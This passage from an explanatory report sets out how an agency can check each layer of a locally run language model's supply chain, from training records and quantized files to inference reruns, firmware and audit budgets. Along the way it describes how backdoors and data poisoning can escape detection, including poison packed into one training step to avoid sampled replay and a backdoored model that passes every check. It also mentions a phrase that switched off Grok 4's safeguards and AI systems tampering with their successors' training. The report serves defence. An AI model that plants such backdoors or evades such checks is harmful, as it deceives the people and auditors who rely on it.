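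The run had roughly 85,000 steps. If a checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter, for the weight and two running averages, it takes up about 19 gigabytes. Saving one every 100 steps then requires about 16 terabytes, and saving one after every step would require about 1,600. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by letting the verifier choose which segments to check during training. The developer hashes a group of checkpoints, the verifier draws segments using a random number generated after the hashing, and the developer deletes the checkpoints that aren't needed.

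*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a kind of record with lower overhead. After each training step, a program on the developer's machine adds a signed entry with short fingerprints of the weights and the data. The program also replays about 1% of the steps during training. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. When enough data was added, removed or substituted for effective poisoning, the method detected the change almost every time. In the same tests, the memorisation method from Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data.

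The practical version assumes the developer can't forge or alter the program that signs the entries, even though it runs on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make forgery and tampering difficult. That may be enough for comparing academic results, but it is a weak basis for trusting a developer with a strong reason to cheat.

The tests also spread the altered data evenly across the run, which makes it easier to catch. If someone adds one poisoned document to each of 250 steps and the verifier replays a random 1% of all steps, the chance of missing every altered step is 0.99^250, or about 8%. If all 250 documents go into one step, the chance of missing it is 99%. They would fit easily, because each step of OPEN-1B's training used 4.7 million tokens and Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000. Poison packed into one step might work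 less well, but a verifier shouldn't count on that. Replaying every step would avoid this problem, and Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will share the work.

### From weights to the downloaded file

Once the weights are finished, the developer can sign them. Sigstore Model Signing and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue both do this by hashing each released file, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest with a private key. A user hashes the downloaded files, compares the hashes with the manifest and checks the signature. If both checks pass, the files haven't changed since the key holder signed them. The user still has to know whose key to expect, and the holder has to keep the private key secret.

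The agency runs the volunteer's 4-bit file, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The volunteer could add a second signature, but would calculate it from the 4-bit file alone, so it wouldn't link that file to the developer's weights. To link them, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same file, or trusted hardware has to certify which program ran on which weights.

In October 2026, Liu and Tsai reported that none of the 198 popular GGUF repositories they examined recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion exactly. In 148 of them, the source weights and any calibration data were available, and only the record of the software environment was missing. GGUF has no field for the compiler, the type of processor or the relevant build settings. Only 19 of the model cards (the descriptions that publishers write) named the version of llama.cpp that made the file.

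The missing information turned out to be small. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. Using only what the model cards told them, they managed one. Two missing settings explained most of the failures:

- **The precision of each tensor.** The label on a 4-bit file refers to a standard mix of precisions, but the publisher had stored some tensors differently.
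- **How the compiler handles a multiplication followed by an addition.** It can merge them into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, and five matched on ARM processors. Two of the three ARM failures differed only in how the files stored blocks of zeros, which doesn't affect the model's answers. The file that failed on both processor types came from an older release of llama.cpp that adapts its code to the processor, and none of the six set-ups the researchers tried could reproduce it.

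Calibration data caused a further problem. Liu and Tsai recalculated one model's calibration statistics from the same text and got slightly different numbers. Using these numbers changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors, so a publisher has to share the statistics themselves.

If an exact rebuild is impossible, the verifier has to accept small differences, which can conceal tampering. Liu and Tsai estimated that about 0.2% of the weights, or about two million in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could change without standing out from normal variation. A carefully chosen edit to far fewer weights could also change a particular answer unnoticed.

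A compiler setting that stops the merging made the 4-bit files identical on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not use this setting by default. Liu and Tsai also propose that whoever converts a model sign a statement listing the hash of the source weights, the exact recipe, the calibration statistics, the build environment and the template. Independent rebuilders could then publish whether they got the same file. The agency would only have to look up their results, and one honest rebuilder could expose a bad file to everyone who had downloaded it.

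### Why the same model can give different numbers

The agency also has to know that the rented server runs the file. The same model can give slightly different numbers each time it receives the same request, so checking this by repeating a request and comparing the answers is not straightforward.

The cause is the same rounding that makes compiled models differ slightly from their originals. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can give different last digits. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and often how many requests the server is processing together. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times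 and produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable token.

### Testing answers against a trusted rerun

DiFR, the method from Karvonen and colleagues, allows for these differences. Inference programs often choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same random numbers. More than 98% of their tokens then match, even with rounding differences. For each token, the verifier calculates

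divergence = highest total in the rerun − rerun's total for the provider's token

The divergence is zero if the provider's token matches the verifier's, small if rounding decided a near-tie, and large if the provider's token was a poor choice. The verifier averages the divergence over many tokens. Checking an answer this way takes less compute than generating it again, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel.

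DiFR almost perfectly detected a provider that had secretly switched to 4-bit weights, using 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's record of the conversation at lower precision, typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. DiFR performed worse when the verifier had to accept answers from several kinds of GPU. In that setting, it failed to detect that the provider of one Qwen model was choosing tokens slightly more randomly than it should. It did detect this when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

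The verifier needs the weights and ideally the seed. For an open-weight model, it can do without the seed by asking the provider to always choose the most probable token. A second version of DiFR compares compressed activations, and it detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But the provider has to save and send the activations, and the activations don't show that the model chose the text.

If altered inference code removed a complaint from one of the agency's summaries, the rerun would probably favour words about the complaint, and the divergence for that summary would be large. An average over thousands of tokens could still hide it, so the agency should also look at the largest values. Karvonen and colleagues likewise recommend tracking rare, large deviations. The rerun has to use the approved system prompt and a template checked against the original, or it will reproduce the effect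 of any instruction hidden in the prompt or template.

### Recomputing every bit

Much of the variation between runs isn't random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified inference software in June 2026 and got identical results, bit for bit, whenever these conditions stayed the same:

- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the quantized form that the server uses
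- the way the server divides the work among GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
- the number of requests the server processes together at each step

The last condition changes constantly, but in the simplest case servers need to record only one number per step. Servers that read new prompts and generate answers in the same step must also record the lengths of the texts. The exceptions were a few routines for weights stored as integers, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

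The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how four NVIDIA GPUs round their results. It exactly reproduced the intermediate values in blocks of the small model Qwen3-4B, including all 71 million that Cankaya compared in an attention block. The program covers only NVIDIA chips and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. None of these tests involved training.

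Exact recomputation gives each checked answer its own pass or fail, so averaging can't hide a single altered summary. The provider stores a hash of one late intermediate result, and the verifier recalculates it for a random sample of answers. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its answers, which is consistent with the formula for random sampling. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 3,200 checks a day would take about three server processors running at 60% of their peak speed, or at least ten times as many including the work of emulating a GPU. The provider must commit to its records before it learns which answers the verifier will check.

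In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) accommodated providers with mixed hardware by measuring how much each operation in a model normally varies between GPUs and setting limits accordingly. Anyone can rerun an answer and challenge it. The two sides then narrow their disagreement down to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, which a small committee checks. In tests on four models, none of the researchers' attempted manipulations stayed within the measured limits. With looser limits derived from theory alone, up to 2.4% succeeded.

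### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A company that sells access to a closed model won't give its weights to every customer who wants to rerun an answer. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed an audit that doesn't require this:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model, which works like a hash.
2. For every answer, the server records the scores behind each token and gives the user a commitment to them.
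3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals itself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider recalculates the scores with the committed model, keeping the same tokens, and proves how far the two sets of scores differ.

For Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 0.017% of tokens when the server ran the model as claimed. This rose to 1.7% when the server used 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when it substituted a smaller model. Auditing a single request detected a substituted model between 42% and 99% of the time, but detected 8-bit arithmetic only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate at below one in 100,000 requests. With 3,000 audits a day, a provider that cheated on a tenth of its requests would very likely be caught within a month.

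This works against a provider that cuts costs, because cheating on only a few requests would save very little. It is much less suited to hidden behaviours, because a server that altered only summaries about one contractor would pass nearly all of the audits. Guo and colleagues also exclude attackers who are willing to use extra computation. Their prototype recalculates the scores in a protected environment on an Intel processor rather than producing purely mathematical proofs, so the auditor has to trust Intel's technology. Other researchers have extracted keys from that technology with cheap equipment.

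A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust hardware. The provider commits to its weights, then returns the answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, and forging one is infeasible if the cryptography is sound. In principle, this method would expose any departure from the committed computation, however rare.

The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took about 44 minutes to prove each token from a model with 7 billion parameters, and another, zkLLM, that took about 13 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion. Even at the faster rate, proving a 400-token summary would take nearly four days. These systems also replace normal GPU arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which GPUs run inefficiently. The figures date from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems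 may be much faster. For now, a provider could realistically prove only a small sample of its answers this way.

| Method | Extra cost | Access the verifier needs | What the verifier has to trust | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | None for the provider in the token version; a rerun of sampled answers for the verifier | Weights, prompts, answers and ideally the seed | Its own copy of the model and software | 4-bit weights from 300 tokens; subtler changes from 1,000 to 5,000 |
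| Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | Small records for the provider; roughly 30 or more processors for 3,200 checks a day | Weights, prompts, answers and a record of the hardware, software and batch sizes | Its own rerun, and that the provider can't change its records later | Any change that affects the hashed result in a checked answer |
| TAO (Yao and colleagues) | 0.3% more delay on Qwen3-8B, plus reruns by challengers | Weights and model structure | That someone will challenge a bad answer, and that most of the committee is honest | Every manipulation tested against the measured limits |
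| IMMACULATE (Guo and colleagues) | Under 1% of the provider's capacity; each proof 400 to 900 times slower than normal use | Ability to send requests | Intel's protected environment, in the prototype | 42–99% of audited requests to a substituted model; 1.3–10.3% with 8-bit arithmetic |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Minutes per token in systems from 2024 and 2025 | The provider's commitment and proof | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Any departure from the committed computation in a proved answer |

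DiFR is the easiest method for the agency to start with. The agency already has the weights, can set the seed because it controls the inference software, and could rerun a sample of summaries overnight on a machine from another supplier.

### What recomputation shows about firmware

If altered firmware made the rented GPU return different results, the verifier could detect the change through exact recomputation, but would not know whether the chip, the firmware or the inference code had caused it.

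Recomputing an answer and getting a match can't confirm which firmware a server has loaded. In Cankaya's tests, minor firmware differences left the outputs identical, whereas a major update to NVIDIA's maths libraries changed some internal values by 1% to 5%. Confirming the firmware version needs hardware attestation. Recomputation would also miss firmware that copied citizens' letters to another computer without changing the summaries, or that changed an answer only when a trigger appeared in a request nobody checked.

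A rerun on the same type of GPU might repeat a fault in the chip's design. Cankaya's program avoids some of this risk by running on an ordinary processor. However, it looks up the results of certain functions, such as exponentials, in tables that Cankaya recorded from real GPUs. If one of those recorded values was wrong, the program would repeat the error and its output would still match the GPU's.

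### A backdoored model that passes every check

Suppose the developer's declared training data includes records that teach the model to drop complaints about one contractor. Replaying the training gives the same weights, because the verifier uses the same records. The developer's signature is valid. An independent rebuilder converts the weights and gets a file identical to the volunteer's 4-bit file. The rented server runs that file correctly, so DiFR finds no unusual divergence, exact recomputation matches, and a zero-knowledge proof would be valid.

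The caseworker still gets a summary with the complaint missing. The checks don't detect the omission because each one compares the system with what its declared parts should produce, and in this case they should produce that summary. Someone would have to find the backdoor by reading the training records or testing the model. The agency could then be confident that the finding applied to the file on its own server, and could use the training records to look for other models trained on the same data.

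## How organisations assess supply-chain risk

No single check covers every layer of the agency's assistant, and running all of them would cost more than the assistant is worth. The agency therefore has to decide which to run first. Governments, industry groups and think tanks publish guidance on how to choose, based mostly on expert judgement. Experts can rank the risks, but a ranking doesn't measure how often each one occurs.

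In October 2025, the main government guidance cited research that around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025). The revised edition, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, gives no percentage and refers only to "several organisations". The vaguer wording is easier to defend, because an organisation can report only the poisoning it has noticed.

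### What the main documents recommend

Agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, joined the revised Australian guidance. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards body OASIS, published *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025). NIST's 2025 taxonomy provides a shared set of names for attacks on AI. OWASP, a non-profit that lists common software weaknesses, has a 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

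| Document | Layers | Recommended checks | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-led guidance | Data, models, software, hardware, outside services | Hashes and signatures, safe file formats, tests of each new version, component inventories, signed firmware | Finding backdoors; firmware from a dishonest vendor |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Data, models, applications, infrastructure | Signed checkpoints, records of every change to the data, two-person code review, secure boot, attestation | How to test for a backdoor; accelerator firmware |
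| NIST taxonomy | Mainly data and models | Mitigations for each class of attack | Audit procedures; firmware |
| OWASP top ten | Data, models, software components | Supplier vetting, component inventories, integrity checks | Audit procedures; accelerator firmware |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Training data, weights, developers' own systems | Data filters and source records, audits with access to the weights, monitoring during use | Volunteers' conversions, chat templates, firmware |

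The Australian-led guidance is the most useful of these for a buyer because it includes a question to ask suppliers about each risk, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" Its advice on planted behaviour is much weaker. The agencies define a backdoor correctly but rely largely on watching for unusual outputs and on performance tests, and a backdoored model does well on ordinary tests.

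The agencies also suggest treating a suspect model with adversarial training, compression or fine-tuning. In experiments, however, adversarial training made the Sleeper Agents backdoors harder to detect, quantization (a form of compression) switched on a planted behaviour, and fine-tuning removed some backdoors but not others.

The guidance on hardware is only a few paragraphs long, and its main checks, signed firmware and verified boot, depend on the vendor being honest. The agencies link data and model risks to codes in NIST's taxonomy, but give no codes for software or hardware risks.

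The Coalition for Secure AI's paper is more specific about records. For example, it recommends that developers document how much of the training data came from each source, because someone could change a model by giving a poisoned source more weight. The coalition also recommends validation testing to confirm that a model has no backdoors, but no available test can confirm this. It lists TensorFlow's SavedModel as a safe alternative to pickle, although researchers have shown that a SavedModel file can run commands when software loads it.

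Banerjee and Aarne discuss planted behaviour in the most depth, but their report covers only the most advanced models and the companies that build them. An agency running a volunteer's copy of an older open-weight model would find little there about its own part of the supply chain.

### Component inventories

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a program and their versions. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models and datasets, along with details such as known limitations. In 2025, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate described AIBOMs only as emerging. The revised edition still calls them emerging, but it also tells organisations to require and maintain one.

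For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI wants a record of each source's version, origin, hash and token count, and of every change made before training. For a deployed system, it also wants a record of the input and output filters, the databases the model searches and the tools it can use.

An inventory is most useful when an organisation learns that a component has been compromised. After the LiteLLM compromise, for instance, an organisation with a complete list of its indirect dependencies could have searched it for the two malicious versions within minutes.

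The inventory contains only what suppliers know and choose to disclose. A poisoned dataset would appear under its usual name with a correct hash, and a backdoored model would look like any other entry. Inventories can also miss details that affect a model's answers, such as the build settings used for conversion. The agency should therefore add several entries of its own:

- hashes of the developer's original weights and of the 4-bit file
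- the conversion recipe and any calibration statistics
- hashes of the chat template, tokenizer and system prompt
- the version and build settings of the inference program
- the driver version and the firmware measurements from the latest attestation report
- the date and result of each check

### Legal duties in December 2026

None of this guidance is binding. The main binding rules in the European Union are the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so many earlier summaries give the wrong dates.

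| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI models must document them and publish a summary of the training content | Since 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market then |
| Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, must meet the AI Act's requirements | From 2 December 2027 |
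| Products must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements | From 11 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, must meet the AI Act's requirements | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | By 2 August 2030 |

The first duty includes giving information to companies that build on the model, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts many openly licensed models from the documentation requirements, but not from the training summary. The agency may therefore get only a broad description of its model's training data, which won't show whether the data included 250 poisoned documents.

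Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that this covers products already on the market, even ones the manufacturer no longer supports. But manufacturers only have to report problems they know about, and they don't have to search old products for them, so a backdoor that nobody has found goes unreported.

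Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives December 2027 as the start of most other duties. These will include a requirement for a software bill of materials, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a post on the software company noze's blog.

The AI Act's most useful rule for auditors is Article 25(4), which will apply along with the other high-risk requirements. It will require the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

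It is unclear how this would apply to a volunteer who converts someone else's model. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. The agency's assistant might also fall outside the high-risk category if it only summarises letters. The high-risk rules would be more likely to apply if its summaries helped decide who receives a benefit.

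### Who might plant a hidden behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne consider hostile states the most likely attackers, because states have the money, the skills and a history of sabotaging technology. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. They are particularly concerned about executives, because a senior leader can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They think terrorist groups are moderately likely to try but less likely than states to succeed.

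They also include AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors. They judged that models at the time probably couldn't do this, but models have improved quickly since, so that judgement may be out of date.

They leave out criminals who want money, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That may be reasonable for a leading AI company, but for the agency it overlooks an obvious suspect, a contractor that might keep a large contract if complaints about it disappeared. The contractor would need only one narrow behaviour in one assistant to make that happen.

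The agency should therefore start its list with those who would gain from a wrong summary, then ask how each could get access. The volunteer can alter the file but has no known reason to. A contractor does have a reason, and could get the access it lacks by paying the volunteer, taking over the volunteer's account or publishing its own conversion under a plausible name.

### Whether training data or distribution comes first

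Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data highest because both outsiders and insiders have ways to plant it. They rank direct edits to weights lower because crude edits leave traces that developers can spot, partly by comparing the model with saved checkpoints. They make an exception for model swaps, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it.

Fogel and colleagues, who tested altered chat templates, point to distribution instead. Someone who repackages a model needs only a file that people will download, not access to the training data or the customer's server. That person can also test the altered file before publishing it, whereas someone who poisons web pages must wait for a developer to train on them and may never learn whether the attack worked.

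Smith and Ingram judge that attacks that use access to a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, provided the attacker has that access. It can be easy to get at the distribution stage. For example, in 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, and the standard installer chose it over the real one.

The argument that weight edits are easy to detect is weaker for customers than for developers. A customer usually has no earlier checkpoints to compare, and a backdoor added by fine-tuning may not leave the same traces as a direct weight edit. In a separate post, Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip the comparison. If the volunteer fine-tuned the model before converting it, the agency would have received a swapped model, the case that also worries Banerjee and Aarne.

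There is little public evidence that anyone has successfully poisoned training data in the real world. Banerjee describes Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites with millions of articles that seem designed for AI companies' web crawlers, but finds no good evidence that the network has changed models through training. In a preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the network's disinformation, mostly on topics with few reliable sources.

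Banerjee finds a case involving xAI's Grok 4 more convincing. The model had trained on many posts by the researcher Pliny the Liberator about getting around safeguards, and a short phrase containing Pliny's name could then switch off its safeguards. Banerjee thinks this was an accident and knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public code repositories. The IAPS report's claim about DeepSeek R1 should therefore count for little in the ranking.

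Attacks on distribution may be more likely to succeed than attacks on training data, but they have a narrower reach. An altered file affects only the people who download it, and comparing it with the original may expose it. Poisoning a leading model's training data could do far more harm, because the effects could reach hundreds of millions of users and pass into later models through synthetic data. Developers of leading models therefore have good reason to start with their data. The agency should start with distribution, because it can check its own files with little effort and can't see the training data.

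Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the general question:

- **A planned poisoning test.** Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. If harmless test behaviours planted in public text often survived filtering and post-training, the case for putting data first would be much stronger.
- **A review of public templates.** Comparing every distinct public template with the developer's original would show how many contain hidden instructions, which nobody currently knows.
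- **Incident records by layer.** The new European reports could show which layer attackers changed and what access they had. Manufacturers send them to national security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so researchers would need those bodies to publish totals.

### The agency's assessment, layer by layer

The evidence column below is about whether an alteration is possible, not how likely it is. The effort column is a rough estimate of the time one engineer who knows the tools would need, excluding machine time.

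| Layer | Who could alter it | Evidence that this is feasible | Check to run | What the check leaves open | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | People who publish online, data contractors, the developer's staff | Strong for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters; weak for subtle ones | Request source records; test summaries of matched letters | Poison missing from the records; triggers missing from the letters | 3 days |
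| Weights | The developer's staff, an intruder, anyone who retrains the model | Strong: many research teams have done it | Verify the developer's signature; run a trigger scanner | A backdoor in the signed weights with a trigger based on meaning | 1 hour for the signature, 1 week for the scan |
| 4-bit conversion | The volunteer, or anyone who controls the volunteer's account | Strong in small models | Convert the signed weights in-house; compare answers before and after | A backdoor already in the signed weights | 2 days |
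| Chat template | The volunteer or the developer | Strong: 18 models of up to 72 billion parameters | Compare it with the developer's original | Instructions in the original | Under 1 hour |
| Inference code and system prompt | Maintainers, packagers, server administrators | Strong: real compromises and unauthorised changes | Accept only approved hashes; block unapproved network connections | Hidden rules in the approved version | 2 days |
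| Firmware | GPU and server makers, the cloud company, an intruder | Moderate: attacks on phone-type GPUs and on workstation cards' memory | Request attestation and look for an independent firmware review | A function the reviewers missed; physical attacks | 3 days, if the cloud company cooperates |
| Chip | The designer, the factory, anyone who handles the board | Weak for language models on GPUs; shown for small image classifiers | Recompute some summaries on another maker's hardware | Triggers outside the sample | 3 days, then a few hours a month |

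The agency can make its own 4-bit file more easily than it can reproduce the volunteer's bit for bit, because a new file doesn't have to match an existing one. Conversion also needs much less memory than running the full model, because the software can process one tensor at a time. The agency should still test the result, since conversion can produce a broken file even when nobody has tampered with it.

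### Deciding which checks are worth the cost

Since nobody knows how often these alterations happen, the agency can calculate how likely one would have to be for a check to pay for itself:

break-even chance = cost of the check / (harm from the alteration × chance that the check catches it)

Suppose a hidden behaviour would cause $1 million of harm. If comparing the template takes $50 of staff time and would catch an alteration 90% of the time, the break-even chance is

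50 / (1,000,000 × 0.9) ≈ 0.006%, or about 1 in 18,000

An outside audit of the model might cost $20,000. At the 22% success rate from AuditBench's hardest group, its break-even chance is

20,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.22) ≈ 9%

The agency should compare the template even if it thinks tampering is very unlikely, but it would need a specific reason for suspicion to justify the audit. If the potential harm were $100 million, the audit would be worthwhile at only a 0.09% chance of tampering. The dollar amounts are invented, but the two checks differ so much that even considerable errors in the amounts would not erase the difference.

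### Checks for a small budget

An agency with about a week of an engineer's time could work in this order:

1. **Convert the developer's signed weights and use the developer's template.** This removes the volunteer from the supply chain, along with anyone who might have taken over the volunteer's account. The agency has no contract with the volunteer and no other good way to check the work.
2. **Fix the software versions and restrict network access.** Attackers have already compromised widely used AI software, and a list of approved connections also limits what undetected malware can send out.
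3. **Test matched letters.** The agency can take 20 letters that contain complaints, make a copy of each for each of its 30 largest contractors, and check the 600 summaries for missing complaints.
4. **Save the inventory and log the text that reaches the model.** If someone later discovers a bad component or a trigger, the agency can find out whether it was affected.

For the letter test, suppose a model with no hidden behaviour accidentally omits 5% of complaints. The agency could look more closely at any contractor with at least five omissions in 20 letters. Such a model would reach that threshold for a given contractor about 0.26% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm among the 30 contractors is about 7%. Repeating the test with new letters would usually show whether an alarm was false. A model that omitted 70% of complaints about one contractor would almost certainly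 reach the threshold, but if it omitted only 20%, the test would miss it about 63% of the time.

This plan leaves out the firmware and chip checks because the evidence that someone could use those layers to change a language model's summaries is weaker, and because the agency depends on the cloud company for access. The agency should still ask for an attestation report if the service includes one.

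### Checks for a high-stakes deployment

If the same assistant decided which complaints reached criminal investigators, the agency would have to consider a skilled attacker who chose the trigger carefully. The order would then change:

1. **Negotiate access before choosing a supplier.** The agency should insist on the weights, the training records and permission to audit them, because it will have little leverage after it has bought the system.
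2. **Complete the small-budget checks.** They remain the cheapest protection, and later audits need to examine the exact files that will run.
3. **Audit the data and the model together.** The auditors should use several methods that work differently, such as trigger scanning, limited fine-tuning and large batches of varied prompts.
4. **Secure the hardware.** This means sole use of the GPUs, error-correcting memory, attestation and control over who can open the servers. The agency should also recompute randomly chosen summaries on hardware from another maker.
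5. **Check every summary during use.** A separate model can compare each summary with its letter and send missing complaints to a person. This can catch a behaviour that appears only after every earlier audit has finished.

The agency should secure the hardware after the model, because genuine hardware will still run a backdoored model. It should secure the hardware earlier if its main suspect is the company that houses the servers.

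For the third step, Banerjee suggests running the entire training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the poisoned records contain the trigger, this could reveal the trigger and the behaviour together. The method would take a lot of computation, and the auditors would need a complete record of the data and some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. It could also miss inductive backdoors, in which a model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from harmless-looking records that contain neither.

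### Reducing the risk that remains

Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. How much this helps depends on how independent the models are. Suppose each of two models has a 5% chance of hiding complaints about the same contractor. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both hide them is 0.25%. If there is a 2% chance that both learned to do so from the same poisoned web pages, the chance that both hide them is at least 2%. The agency should ask whether either model trained on the other's outputs, and should avoid running both on the same inference software and the same type of chip.

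Contracts can give a buyer access that it couldn't get through technical skill. NCSC New Zealand recommends terms that cover audit rights, the use of customer data and the division of security responsibilities, and that require suppliers to report incidents. The buyer should add terms that provide access to the weights and training records, advance notice of any change to the model or its software, and time to test the new version before it goes live. It also needs attestation reports and notice of firmware updates from the cloud company.

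The agency also has to repeat the relevant checks after each update. A new 4-bit file needs another template comparison and another letter test. A new version of the inference program needs a new hash and a comparison of its answers with the old version's. New firmware needs new reference measurements and a review that covers that version. The agency should rerun the letter test when it hires a new contractor, because the existing test letters won't contain that name.

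To limit the harm from anything these measures miss, the agency should show caseworkers the original letter beside each summary and prevent the assistant from closing complaints or contacting anyone.
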